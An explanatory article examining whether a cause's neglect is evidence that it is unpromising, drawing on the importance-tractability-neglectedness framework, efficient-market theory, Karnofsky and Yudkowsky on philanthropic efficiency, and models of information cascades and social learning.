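# Neglectedness as evidence that a cause is unpromising

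## Why neglected problems are thought to offer more

Cause prioritisation means comparing the world's problems to find where an extra dollar or an extra year of work would do the most good. A "cause" is any problem that money or work could go to, such as malaria or asteroid impacts, and the fewer resources it already receives, the more neglected it is. Most people who make these comparisons count neglect in a cause's favour, because if almost nobody works on a problem, the easiest progress is probably still there to make. But neglect may also be a warning about the cause. Perhaps capable people have already looked at the problem and left it alone because they judged it unimportant or hopeless. The inference from neglect is the step from "few people work on this" to "this is probably less promising than it looks". It challenges the reasoning in favour of neglected causes, which a small group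 of donors and researchers worked out from 2012 onwards.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The reasoning was developed at GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors. In 2012 its staff suspected that choosing a cause was the most important decision foundations made and the one they thought about least carefully, with philanthropists mostly choosing "from the heart". GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection* listed some qualities of a good philanthropic cause: a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, which businesses, voters and local charity are unlikely to close unaided; few other strong philanthropic funders; and good results from those already involved.

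GiveWell had heard of a philanthropist who avoided global health, reasoning that the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities there. GiveWell thought this was partly right, but it also took the success of existing funders as a sign that a field had room for more. So even in this early version of the argument, GiveWell treated other people's activity both as using up opportunities and as evidence of how good those opportunities are.

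A year later, GiveWell (2013) settled on three questions for each cause: what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. It looked for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to their importance and tractability. The project behind this work, GiveWell Labs, later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the framework to GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky. It credits the quantitative version to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who developed it in late 2014. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, then based its comparisons of problems on Cotton-Barratt's version.

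The definitions in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* run as follows. Importance (or scale) is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability (or solvability) is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve; 80,000 Hours uses a doubling. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem, which in the formula becomes the proportional increase that one more dollar represents. Multiplied together, they give:

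(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate units cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is the cause's marginal value. This is an identity, so it holds for any cause, provided someone can estimate the three terms. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, pointed out that most people probably use the factors as rough points for or against a cause, rather than in this strict sense.

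Differences in neglectedness can be very large. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on fighting factory farming. To handle such ranges, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a tenfold difference. A cause receiving $1 million a year gets 10 points for neglectedness, and one receiving $100 million gets 6. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking once the totals differ by four points, so a hundredfold difference in funding can decide a comparison if the other two factors tie.

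According to the November 2025 version of its *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving still uses the three criteria but puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, which has proved hard to judge in advance. All else equal, it still prefers the less crowded cause. One of its examples is that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts roughly 100 times the research funding.

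### Diminishing returns

The usual reason for expecting more from neglected problems is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar goes to something a little worse. In a talk that compared doing good to mining gold, Cotton-Barratt (2016) described a site where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, later ones need shovels, and the last need heavy machinery for every further ounce.

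80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* describes how the charity Malaria Consortium sends treatments first to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine scarcest, so later donations go to places where they save fewer lives. It also cites an estimate that, in the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 (in 2025 dollars). Large funders have since funded most of those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes still open to donors cost around $3,000 per life saved.

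Diminishing returns alone do not tell us how much better the neglected cause is. For that we need the shape of the curve, and the usual assumption is a logarithm. Let F be the spending on a cause and let the good it does be V ln F, where ln is the natural logarithm and V is a constant for that cause. Every doubling of spending then adds the same amount of good, V ln 2 or about 0.69V, whether it takes the cause from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. The good done by the next dollar is the derivative of V ln F with respect to F:

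marginal value = V/F

Take two causes with the same V, one receiving $1 million and the other $100 million. The next dollar yields V/1,000,000 in the first and V/100,000,000 in the second, so it does 100 times as much good in the first. (This is for small gifts. A gift of $1 million would add 0.69V to the first cause and about 0.01V to the second, a ratio of roughly 70, because the gift itself uses up some of the neglected cause's advantage.)

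The factor of 100 depends on the assumption that the good done grows with the logarithm of spending. If it grew with the square root instead, returns would still diminish, but the ratio would be only 10. Cotton-Barratt argued for the logarithmic assumption in a series of essays in 2014.

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt first considers a single problem, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumes that the problem is solved once total effort reaches some threshold, and that we don't know even the order of magnitude of that threshold. If we treat every order of magnitude between a lower bound x and an upper bound y as equally likely, the chance of success by the time effort reaches z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success. If z units of effort haven't solved the problem, the chance that the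 next unit will is 1/(z ln(y/z)), which is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already made.

In a companion essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt turned this into a marginal value of kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and k measures how likely further effort is to succeed. B corresponds to importance, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness. He had not set out to reproduce GiveWell's three factors, and took the match as some evidence that they were sound. A variant of the formula gives $22 of expected benefit per dollar for fusion, using made-up but plausible inputs: $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times today's resources.

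Cotton-Barratt's second argument concerns whole fields. *Theory behind logarithmic returns* assumes that a field contains many separate problems, whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly across several orders of magnitude and have no particular relation to their benefits. Solving the problems at one order of magnitude then takes about ten times as much effort as solving those at the order below, but yields roughly the same total benefit, so benefits again grow logarithmically with effort. This approximation is less accurate for small fields. When he modelled 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, with people working on all of them in parallel, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic growth. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

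Both arguments concern what to expect when little is known about a problem, and neither measures how returns behave in any particular cause. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most plausibly logarithmic but allows that they could diminish faster or slightly slower.

### What the comparison holds fixed

The hundredfold advantage assumes that both causes have the same V, which in the framework's terms is importance multiplied by tractability (if doubling the resources solves a share s of a problem, V is the value of solving all of it times s/ln 2). If the V of the cause with $1 million is a hundredth of the other's, the next dollar does equal good in both. If it is a thousandth, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the crowded cause.

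V could plausibly differ that much between two causes that look alike from outside, even though Cotton-Barratt argued that tractability usually matters less than the other two factors. His reason was that the amount of work still needed enters the formula only through a logarithm, so raising the upper bound on a problem's difficulty from 100 times the effort so far to a million times lowers the estimate only by a factor of three. But this applies to problems that are plausibly soluble and might be easy. Two other components of his k do not enter through a logarithm: the probability that anyone will ever solve the problem, and whether success is at all plausible at the current stage. Either can bring V close to zero. Perpetual motion machines, for example, are extremely neglected, but V is close to zero because it is so unlikely that anyone will ever build one.

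An expert who considered the problem and decided against it might also know about those two components. The inference from neglect is therefore compatible with the formula V/F, but not with holding V fixed while F varies. If people with good judgement steer money away from causes with low V, then a small F is itself some evidence of a small V, and an outsider who assigns two causes the same V based on how they look will tend to overrate the neglected one. Similar reasoning applies in the theory of efficient markets to a stock that looks too cheap.

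The three-factor identity does not avoid this problem, because it moves the whole difficulty into the estimate of tractability. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a critique posted on the EA Forum, points out that 80,000 Hours gave nearly constant solvability scores to the problems it ranked. When solvability barely varies, a more neglected problem ranks higher almost automatically. If neglected problems offered no higher marginal value on average, we would expect their solvability scores to be systematically lower.

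80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is "only a good proxy if the area is being neglected for bad ...", but argues that society's ways of doing good are so inefficient that neglect remains a good sign, other things equal. One of its own examples shows how an area can be neglected for a good reason. Ageing lies behind almost two-thirds of global ill health, yet only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its physical causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. Anyone who gave ageing full credit for neglect and an average score for tractability would be ignoring those scientists' absence as evidence that the problem is hard.

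Lead poisoning is a contrasting case. According to Coefficient Giving, it causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but attracted only $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding before 2024, around a hundredth of what malaria or tuberculosis received. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the authorities acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Coefficient Giving therefore had evidence on tractability that did not depend on funders' interest, and did not have to guess at V from the low funding.

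### When the first dollars do little

There is also a reason to doubt V/F for the most neglected causes that doesn't depend on what other people know. As F approaches zero, V/F grows without limit, which would wrongly imply that the first dollar spent on any problem is worth more than any sum spent elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt himself warned that the approximation can break down near the beginning of a field.

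New work has fixed costs, such as registering an organisation, learning the subject and hiring people, and a sole employee must also do the accounts. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that a fifth employee is often more valuable than the fourth, because staff can specialise and fixed costs are spread over more people. Total output then follows an S-shaped curve, steepening at first and flattening only later. Donny Feng extends this argument to whole causes, such as alternatives to meat, where early money pays for infrastructure and learning that make later money more effective.

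How much a funding threshold matters depends on the size of the donor. Suppose a cause has received $1 million but achieves nothing until it has $2 million, after which its benefits grow with the logarithm of total funding. A gift of $10,000 accomplishes nothing unless others follow. A gift of $3 million takes the total to $4 million and yields 0.69V, about 23 times what it would yield in a cause with the same V that already had $100 million.

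In business, a firm with increasing returns can expand and undercut its rivals until those returns run out. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* notes that charities have no comparably reliable mechanism, since donors may not notice that a larger budget would make the work cheaper per unit of good, so some causes could stay stuck at the early stage where returns are still increasing. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns occur mostly in organisations and in issues with fewer than 100 people working on them, and that broad problem areas normally show diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving reports from its own grantmaking that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far, but it can pay a field's set-up costs by itself. Its fund for reducing lead exposure spent $42 million in its first year.

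## The argument from efficient markets, premise by premise

People who distrust neglected causes often reason like the economist in a joke. His wife points to a $10 bill on the pavement, and he replies that there can't be one, because someone would already have picked it up. The economist John Kay thinks the man is usually right, because people rarely drop banknotes, others quickly pick them up, and something that looks like a $10 bill is probably litter.

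Slate Star Codex's *Money On The Ground* (2014) makes the reasoning more plausible with the example of a $20 bill that has lain in the middle of Times Square all week. Huge crowds would have walked past it, so it is more likely to be a picture somebody painted on the ground than a real bill. If the bill had just fallen, anyone might be the first to notice it. What we can infer from an untouched bill therefore depends on how many people have passed it, for how long, and whether they could reach it. One reader of the post raised the case of a bill on the ground at a clinic for back injuries, where people might notice it but be unable to bend down and pick it up.

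### Why it works in finance, and where it stops

Economists worked out this reasoning most fully for share prices. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. As he pointed out, that is too general to test, so he restated it in terms of expected returns. Let r be the return on a share over the coming period, r* the return that investors require from a share with that much risk, and Φ some body of information available today. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if

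E(r − r* | Φ) = 0

which means that nobody who knows only Φ can choose trades that beat r* on average. Fama reviewed tests in which Φ contained only past prices, tests in which it also contained public announcements, and tests of whether some investors profited from private information. He found no important evidence against efficiency in the first two groups and limited evidence in the third. Even so, he regarded the full hypothesis as an extreme one and did not expect it to be literally true.

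Prices stay close to this standard because traders can make money by correcting errors. Suppose a share sells for $80 and a few traders learn that it is worth $100. Each can profit by buying it, without having to persuade anyone else, and their buying pushes the price up until the profit is gone. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* attributes efficiency to competition, relatively free entry and cheap information. A market can be efficient even if many investors are ignorant, provided enough informed ones have the money to trade. So when a share looks too cheap to an amateur, he has good reason to think the professionals know something he doesn't.

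Even financial markets can't be perfectly efficient. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz started from the fact that information costs money. If prices already contained everything that informed traders knew, those traders would earn nothing to cover that expense, and they would stop gathering information. Prices would then contain no information, and someone could profit by gathering it again, so a perfectly efficient market can't be stable.

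In their model, some traders pay a cost c to learn something about the return on a risky asset. The others try to work it out from the price, which random changes in supply partly obscure. Traders keep buying the information until the informed do no better, after costs, than the uninformed. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solved, as long as some traders buy the information and others don't, the squared correlation between the price and what the informed traders know is

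1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where a measures aversion to risk and n is the quality of the information (the part of the return's variance that it explains, divided by the part that it doesn't). With n = 1, the expression comes to about 0.89 if ac is 0.05 and about 0.51 if ac is 0.2, so prices contain much less information when it costs four times as much. Judging a cause can be expensive too, and someone who does it well can't recover the cost by trading. We should therefore expect less knowledge to lie behind the neglect of a cause that takes years to assess than behind the neglect of one that takes an afternoon.

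Traders may also know that a price is wrong but be unable to bet enough against it. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, and in textbooks it requires no capital and carries no risk. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagined two identical contracts for German bonds, one trading in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts up DM6,500 in deposits. If both prices move to DM242,500, he makes DM5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, he must pay out DM5,000 at once, even though the gap has doubled, making the trade more attractive.

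Most such traders manage other people's money. Their investors see only the loss, so they may reasonably suspect incompetence and withdraw their funds. Specialists can therefore have the least money to trade with when prices are most wrong. Kay judged the efficient-market hypothesis "90 per cent true" and thought a few skilled searchers might still find the other 10 per cent worth pursuing.

### From shares to causes

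The stock market supplies informed people, a reward for being right and a way to act. Anyone who wants to reason in the same way about a cause has to show that something similar exists there. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Capable people and institutions are looking for good ways to improve the world.
2. They would have noticed this cause.
3. They can judge how promising it is.
4. If they judged it promising, they would want to act.
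5. They are able to act.
6. They have not acted.
7. So the cause is probably less promising than it looks.

If steps 1 to 5 are true, somebody would already have taken up any promising cause, so the neglect of this one counts against it. But the steps have to be true of the same people, or at least of people who can find each other. If a scientist understands the problem and a foundation has the money, but neither has heard of the other, neither will take up the cause.

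Each step of the argument can fail, and an outsider can often see signs that it has. People may not be looking for promising causes at all. According to *How efficient is the charitable market*, a post on the EA Forum, when GiveWell's founders first asked charities for evidence of impact, some replied that no donor had ever asked them before. If donors don't compare causes, we can learn very little about a cause from their indifference to it.

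A problem may also be so new or obscure that nobody has considered it, like a dollar bill dropped on the pavement a minute ago. In that case we would expect to find no sceptical reviews, no declined proposals, and nobody in neighbouring fields who remembers discussing it.

Perhaps people did consider the cause but couldn't tell whether it was any good. The investors in Shleifer and Vishny's model don't understand what their trader is doing, so they judge him by his past returns. A foundation that judged causes by past results would likewise pass over any cause too new to have any. If capable reviewers reach opposite verdicts, or their only complaint is that the cause has no track record, they probably couldn't judge it. Another reader of the Slate Star Codex post described a bill that stays on the ground because everyone is so sure it's fake that nobody checks.

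Some people understand the cause but don't want to act. They may not share the values that make it matter, their careers may reward other work, or they may hope someone else will pay for a benefit everyone will enjoy. Experts in this position often agree that the problem is serious but carry on with other work. Other people want to act but are stopped by an obstacle they can usually name, such as a legal ban or the lack of a laboratory or enough money.

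It may also be false that nobody has acted. In 2012 GiveWell became interested in meta-research (efforts to improve how researchers do research) and could find no major foundation working on it. GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013) reported that further investigation had found many existing efforts and several interested funders. Other foundations were often funding such projects as part of their work on a particular field, without calling them meta-research.

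### Four conclusions, and how firmly they follow

"Less promising than it looks" could mean that solving the problem would do little good, or that extra effort would solve little of it. Both would lower V in the formula V/F, where F is the spending on a cause. But they call for different responses, because a new method or instrument can make a problem once judged hopeless solvable within a few years, while new technology is less likely to change a judgment that a problem is unimportant.

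Work on the cause might also do harm, which would make V negative. For example, a biologist might want to warn the public about an easy way to make a virus more dangerous. Colleagues who have thought of the same method may be keeping quiet because a warning would spread it. They can't explain their silence without revealing the method, so an outsider could easily mistake it for an oversight, and acting on that mistake would do more harm than wasting a grant.

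Finally, others may already be handling the problem under another name. In that case F is larger than it seems, but that is no reason to lower V. If anything, their funding suggests that the problem matters and that they think it can be solved. A newcomer to meta-research, for example, would have had to ask what existing funders had left undone.

None of these conclusions follows with certainty. If each of steps 1 to 5 has a 90% chance of holding, given that the steps before it hold, then somebody takes up about 59% of promising causes (0.9⁵) and the other 41% stay neglected. Neglect would still be some evidence against a cause if more than 41% of unpromising causes stayed neglected, but it would be far from decisive. Each step would need a 99% chance of holding for 95% of promising causes to find a backer.

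A reader of the Slate Star Codex post mocked people who miss this distinction with an exchange between two economists. One suggests that checklists or roundabouts could greatly improve outcomes, and the other answers that if anything so simple worked, everyone would already be doing it.

Some evidence against a cause may be too weak to change a donor's decision. Of the two causes that looked equally valuable, one received $1 million and the other $100 million. If neglect of the first persuades a donor to halve their estimate of its V, the next dollar still does 50 times as much good there as in the second.

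### How efficient is philanthropy?

Holden Karnofsky's *Broad market efficiency* gives his view of how far something like these steps holds in practice. He imagined a "broad market" in which people are rewarded for doing good, though not always with money, and so tend to take the easiest opportunities first. He thought efficiency varied by degree, from markets where only the most talented and dedicated people can consistently do better than everyone else to markets where fairly little talent or dedication is enough.

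When GiveWell began, Karnofsky believed that charitable funding almost exclusively followed good stories, so he expected to find many excellent projects that were unfunded because they lacked emotional appeal. By 2013 he thought the market for charitable funding was substantially, though not overwhelmingly, more efficient than he had first believed. The programmes with the best evidence could often attract major funders. Staff at large foundations, including the Gates and Hewlett foundations, struck him as well informed and relatively analytical. He had also found hardly any fully worked-out and compelling proposals without a funder, although he thought this was largely because people write proposals only once a funder has shown strong interest.

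Even risks that sound far-fetched had funders. Tens of millions of dollars were going to asteroid detection, and the expected number of deaths from impacts had become fairly low. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had closed its biosecurity programme after US government spending on biodefence rose from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget. (Sloan took some credit for the increase, which did not convince Karnofsky.)

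Karnofsky attributed all this to the desire for recognition, pride in doing a job well, and altruism. Foundation staff had often told GiveWell that they were drawn to areas because others neglected them. He concluded that it was nearly impossible to find a promising idea that everyone ignored, though many might be underfunded. One or two unusual funders can be enough to meet a cause's funding needs, so he thought there was no substitute for finding out who was working on it. This counts against inferring that a cause is neglected from how strange or unappealing it sounds.

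Karnofsky thought that some good opportunities remained, and he had become more confident that hardly anyone, if anyone, chose causes strategically. If philanthropy had been extremely inefficient, GiveWell could have looked for projects that met nearly every criterion and given low priority to any cause where none soon appeared. If it had been extremely efficient, GiveWell might have relied on its staff's personal interests and experience, where they were most likely to know something others didn't. As he saw it, though, finding good opportunities took a lot of work, and he was suspicious of any project that looked too good to be true.

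Some people nevertheless thought he had shown that charity is an efficient market, and *How efficient is the charitable market* was written to correct that impression. Donors can do far more good by following GiveWell's recommendations than by giving to the average charity, but GiveWell has found it surprisingly hard to improve on the Gates Foundation's work in global health. The EA Forum's *Market efficiency of philanthropy* gives vaccine distribution as another case where outsiders struggle to find a funding gap, because the evidence is so strong that large institutions generally pay for it. An unfunded vaccine programme should therefore arouse more suspicion than an unfunded project in a field where few donors ask about results.

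In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the essayist Brian Tomasik objected that almost any topic has somebody working on it, and that what matters is whether they have enough money. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell had found major funders in every promising cause it had looked into. Since nobody seemed to be reviewing causes systematically, he thought some other force must be pushing people towards promising causes that others ignored, and that it might also push them towards badly underfunded ones. The inference is reasonable, but GiveWell could only look into causes it had heard of, and a cause with no funders is less likely to have advocates to bring it to GiveWell's attention. The force could also weaken once a cause has its first funder and no longer seems ignored.

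Tomasik also pointed out that donors have no common unit of good, so the market should be less efficient for anyone with unusual values. Few people care nearly as much about the suffering of insects as about that of large animals, and someone who did would find opportunities that others did not want. Karnofsky agreed, but thought that such a person should wonder whether their values were mistaken, because introspection about values is not perfectly reliable. Tomasik accepted this to the extent that other people are trying to answer the same moral question. If values differ from person to person in detailed and random ways, there is less to learn from disagreement.

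Karnofsky also argued that if progress against malaria leads other donors to move on to more important problems, a gift to fight malaria does some good on those problems too. The more efficient the broad market is, the more we should expect this to happen, and the less it matters which cause a donor chooses.

### When a failing system has no easy openings

The economist in the joke and the donor who sees neglected causes everywhere are both guessing how well society uses its opportunities. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to replace the guess with an analysis of incentives. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, took the book's question to be when, if ever, it is rational to act as if you know better than the leading experts. Yudkowsky's answer relies on distinguishing efficiency, inexploitability and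 adequacy.

A price is efficient relative to a person if that person can't predict which way it will move on average. It may still move a lot when news arrives.

A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from its errors, even when the errors are visible. Someone who expects a share price to fall can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. Nobody can do this with a particular house. Yudkowsky imagined a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 fund managers who foresee a fall. The optimists bid prices up until half of them drop out, and the fund managers cannot short the houses to push prices back down. But if a house were clearly too cheap, a fund manager would buy it.

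Adequacy concerns how well a system turns resources into something people want. A society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken all the obvious opportunities to save lives that cheaply, and inadequate at that rate if any remain.

An inadequate system can still offer a newcomer no easy gain. Yudkowsky's example is a simplified academic field in which researchers pursue citations, grantmakers pursue prestige, and a project needs one of each. Nobody in this field does a project that would produce 100 years of healthy life per dollar but few citations and little prestige. If the grantmakers cared mainly about health, a single altruistic researcher could get the project done by accepting fewer citations and applying for a grant. But because both groups want something else, an altruistic researcher probably can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder probably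 can't find a qualified researcher. Anyone entering the field with a better idea also has to compete for grants and journal space with people who put all their effort into winning them.

Most people in this field don't want to act (step 4), and the few who do are unable to (step 5). The project's neglect is therefore almost no evidence that its V is low. A newcomer should still expect trouble, because whatever stopped the earlier altruists is probably still there. Yudkowsky thought that individuals who aren't billionaires usually can't fix such systems. A funder rich enough to hire researchers and support their careers could supply both halves of the project, and the neglect would be an opportunity for that funder.

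Good opportunities are also more likely to remain untried where nobody else is competing for them. Yudkowsky's wife had a winter depression that the standard treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp, had not cured. He found no trials of much more light, but did not conclude from this that the idea must be bad. He hung more than 100 bulbs around their apartment and reported that this seemed to have mostly cured her. One patient without a comparison is weak evidence for the treatment, but the test was cheap for what it might achieve, and he needed no grant or journal to run it. He did not expect it to make him rich or famous, because many capable people compete for money and fame.

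Yudkowsky warned that anyone who relaxes their self-scepticism even slightly can invent an argument that almost any system is inadequate. One of his examples is in dispute. He wrote that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy before 2013 cost the country trillions of dollars in growth, and that he could see the mistake without being an expert. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that he was wrong in a way that undermines a key point of the book. One critic thought that the later policy change did not have the effect Yudkowsky described. Another reader replied that the Bank had never carried out the policy he favoured, so nobody had tested his view.

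## How strong the evidence from neglect is

The steps of the argument from efficient markets can hold to any degree, so neglect may lower our estimate of how likely a cause is to be promising by a lot or hardly at all. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by the probability of that observation if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a cause is promising, and the observation is that somebody hasn't supported it. A ratio of 1 leaves our estimate unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. To update the estimate, we convert the probability to odds (a 20% chance is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 0.25), multiply by the ratio, and convert the result back to a probability.

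### What a refusal is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator who examines a cause declines to support it with probability 0.6 if it is promising and 0.95 if it isn't. Even a good foundation turns down most of the promising causes it examines, because it has limited money and staff. The likelihood ratio for one refusal is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, so a refusal lowers a 20% chance that the cause is promising to about 14%.

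Ten refusals are much stronger evidence if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the cause is promising, learning one evaluator's decision doesn't help us predict another's. We can then multiply the ten ratios to get about 0.01, which lowers the probability that the cause is promising from 20% to about 0.25%.

Now suppose each evaluator had only a 5% chance of examining the cause. The probability that an evaluator doesn't support it is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98 if the cause is promising, and 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 if it isn't. The ratio is about 0.98, so ten evaluators not supporting the cause lowers the probability that it is promising only from 20% to about 17%. It would take about 260 of these evaluators to provide as much evidence as ten who had certainly examined the cause.

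In this example, support is stronger evidence than refusal. An evaluator backs 40% of promising causes and 5% of the others. Support is therefore 8 times as likely for a promising cause, and a single backer raises the probability that a cause is promising from 20% to 67%. One backer outweighs four refusals but not five.

Real evaluators may be better or worse than these invented ones at telling good from bad. One measure comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where two committees judged the same 882 papers in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23.0% of the papers, at an acceptance rate of 22.7%. Random decisions would have differed on about 35%. So one committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted, and about 85% of those the other rejected. If we treat acceptance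 by one committee as a rough sign of quality, the likelihood ratio for rejection by the other is about 0.6, close to the invented figure.

Refusals from very selective evaluators are weaker evidence. If the conference had accepted only the papers its committees picked for talks, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with three in common. The ratio for a rejection would then have been about 0.92. A foundation that takes up a tiny fraction of the causes it hears about is similarly selective, and judging a whole cause is presumably harder than judging a finished paper.

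### When nobody may have looked

Foundations announce their grants but seldom the causes they considered and rejected, so an outsider usually can't tell whether they rejected a cause or never considered it. In *Biased Social Learning*, Herrera and Hörner (2012) model this situation. People come across an investment at random times, and each has some private evidence about whether it is good. Later arrivals can see who invested and when, but not who declined or whether anyone else had the chance to invest.

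A simplified version shows what matters. Let m be the number of people who would be expected to have examined a cause by now, and let q₁ and q₀ be the chances that an examiner supports it if it is promising and if it isn't. If people come across the cause at random and judge it independently, the likelihood ratio for seeing no support at all is

e^(−m(q₁ − q₀))

With the earlier figures of 0.4 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.84 when m is 0.5 and 0.03 when m is 10. If people keep coming across the cause, m grows over time, so 20 years of neglect is stronger evidence against the cause than two years.

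In the full model, people learn from the lack of earlier investors. The longer nobody has invested, the stronger someone's private evidence must be before they will. If there is a limit to how strong one person's evidence can be, everyone may eventually give up on a good investment, suspecting that others have already considered it and declined. Herrera and Hörner suggest that this could happen to entrepreneurs and scientists with a new idea.

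People also seem to read too much into a lack of investors. In an experiment by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, reported in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, 195 people in groups of 3, 10 or 19 decided in turn whether to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. They knew how many people before them had invested, but not how many had declined or their own place in the queue.

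Someone who has a good signal and sees no investors should still invest, because they may simply be early in the queue. In a group of 19, the likelihood ratio for seeing no investors is about 0.43, the same as for a single bad signal. This almost cancels the person's own good signal but never outweighs it. In the experiment, people in this position invested 71% of the time in groups of three, but only 46% of the time in groups of 10 and 41% in groups of 19. The odds that the project was good were almost even in the larger groups, so declining cost people very little on average. The result is therefore better evidence of how people tend to think than of a costly mistake.

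According to the theory behind the experiment, the inference from neglect fails if everyone follows it. If everyone refused to invest whenever they saw no earlier investors, nobody would invest, whether the project was good or bad. The lack of investors would then carry no information, and people would do better to follow their own signals. So neglect can be evidence against a cause only if some people are willing to support neglected causes when they find good ones.

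### Why refusals are rarely independent

We could multiply the ratios for the ten refusals only because each evaluator judged the cause independently. In practice, people watch one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper that one journal has rejected. A referee at a second journal who hears of this, and knows they could misjudge the paper, should lean towards rejecting it too. If they do reject it, a third referee has even more reason to do the same, and at some point a referee should reject the paper whatever they think of it. This is called an information cascade. People copy earlier choices, so many choices carry only as much information as a few.

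*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example of how badly people can go wrong by following others' choices. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, each seeing the earlier choices. They all start out believing that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each has a private clue, equally reliable for everyone. Ninety-nine of the clues favour B, but the one person whose clue favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's clue cancels the first person's, which leaves her with the original 51%, so she also goes to A. She would have done so whatever her clue, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, even though their clues taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

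In the simplest cascade model, an option is equally likely to be good or bad, each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and anyone who is undecided tosses a coin. Once refusals outnumber acceptances by two, everybody refuses from then on. The probability that the crowd settles on the right choice is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

With p = 0.7 this is about 75%, hardly better than the 70% each person would achieve alone. If people could see one another's signals and not just their choices, a large enough crowd would almost certainly choose correctly.

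The likelihood ratio for a crowd that has settled on refusing is therefore about 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. It is the same whether 3 or 300 people have refused, and it lowers a 50% chance that the option is good to 25%. Ten independent refusals based on equally good signals would lower it to about 0.02%.

Copying starts even sooner when people recognise a leader. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the theory by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), points out that if the first person is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, the second should defer at once, and so should everyone after. If smaller foundations follow a large one in this way, their decisions not to fund a cause add no evidence against it beyond the large foundation's refusal.

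Lung transplants are a real example. When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, they are offered to patients in a fixed order of priority. A medical team deciding late in the queue can work out that teams ahead of it showed interest and then refused. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (Doval, Echenique and colleagues, 2024) analysed two years of these decisions at one large organ procurement organisation. Teams further down the queue were more likely to refuse, even after allowing for the measured characteristics of donors and patients. For 47% of the lungs, every matched patient refused, although the organisation starts offering lungs only if it considers them usable. *The Sound of Silence*, a study of the US kidney market, also found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality.

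The refusals were informative, however. Doval and colleagues simulated a system that hid each patient's place in the queue. Patients accepted more lungs, but those who received one benefited less on average, partly because they could no longer learn from earlier refusals. Recipients did best, and the process went fastest, when each team could see the private assessments of all the teams ahead of it. If the same holds for funders, their reasons for declining a cause are more informative than the fact that they declined, so it can be useful to find out why a problem was left alone. In the lung model, a refusal is also a worse sign when the patient stood to gain a lot, and a refusal by the funder best suited to a cause should likewise count more against it.

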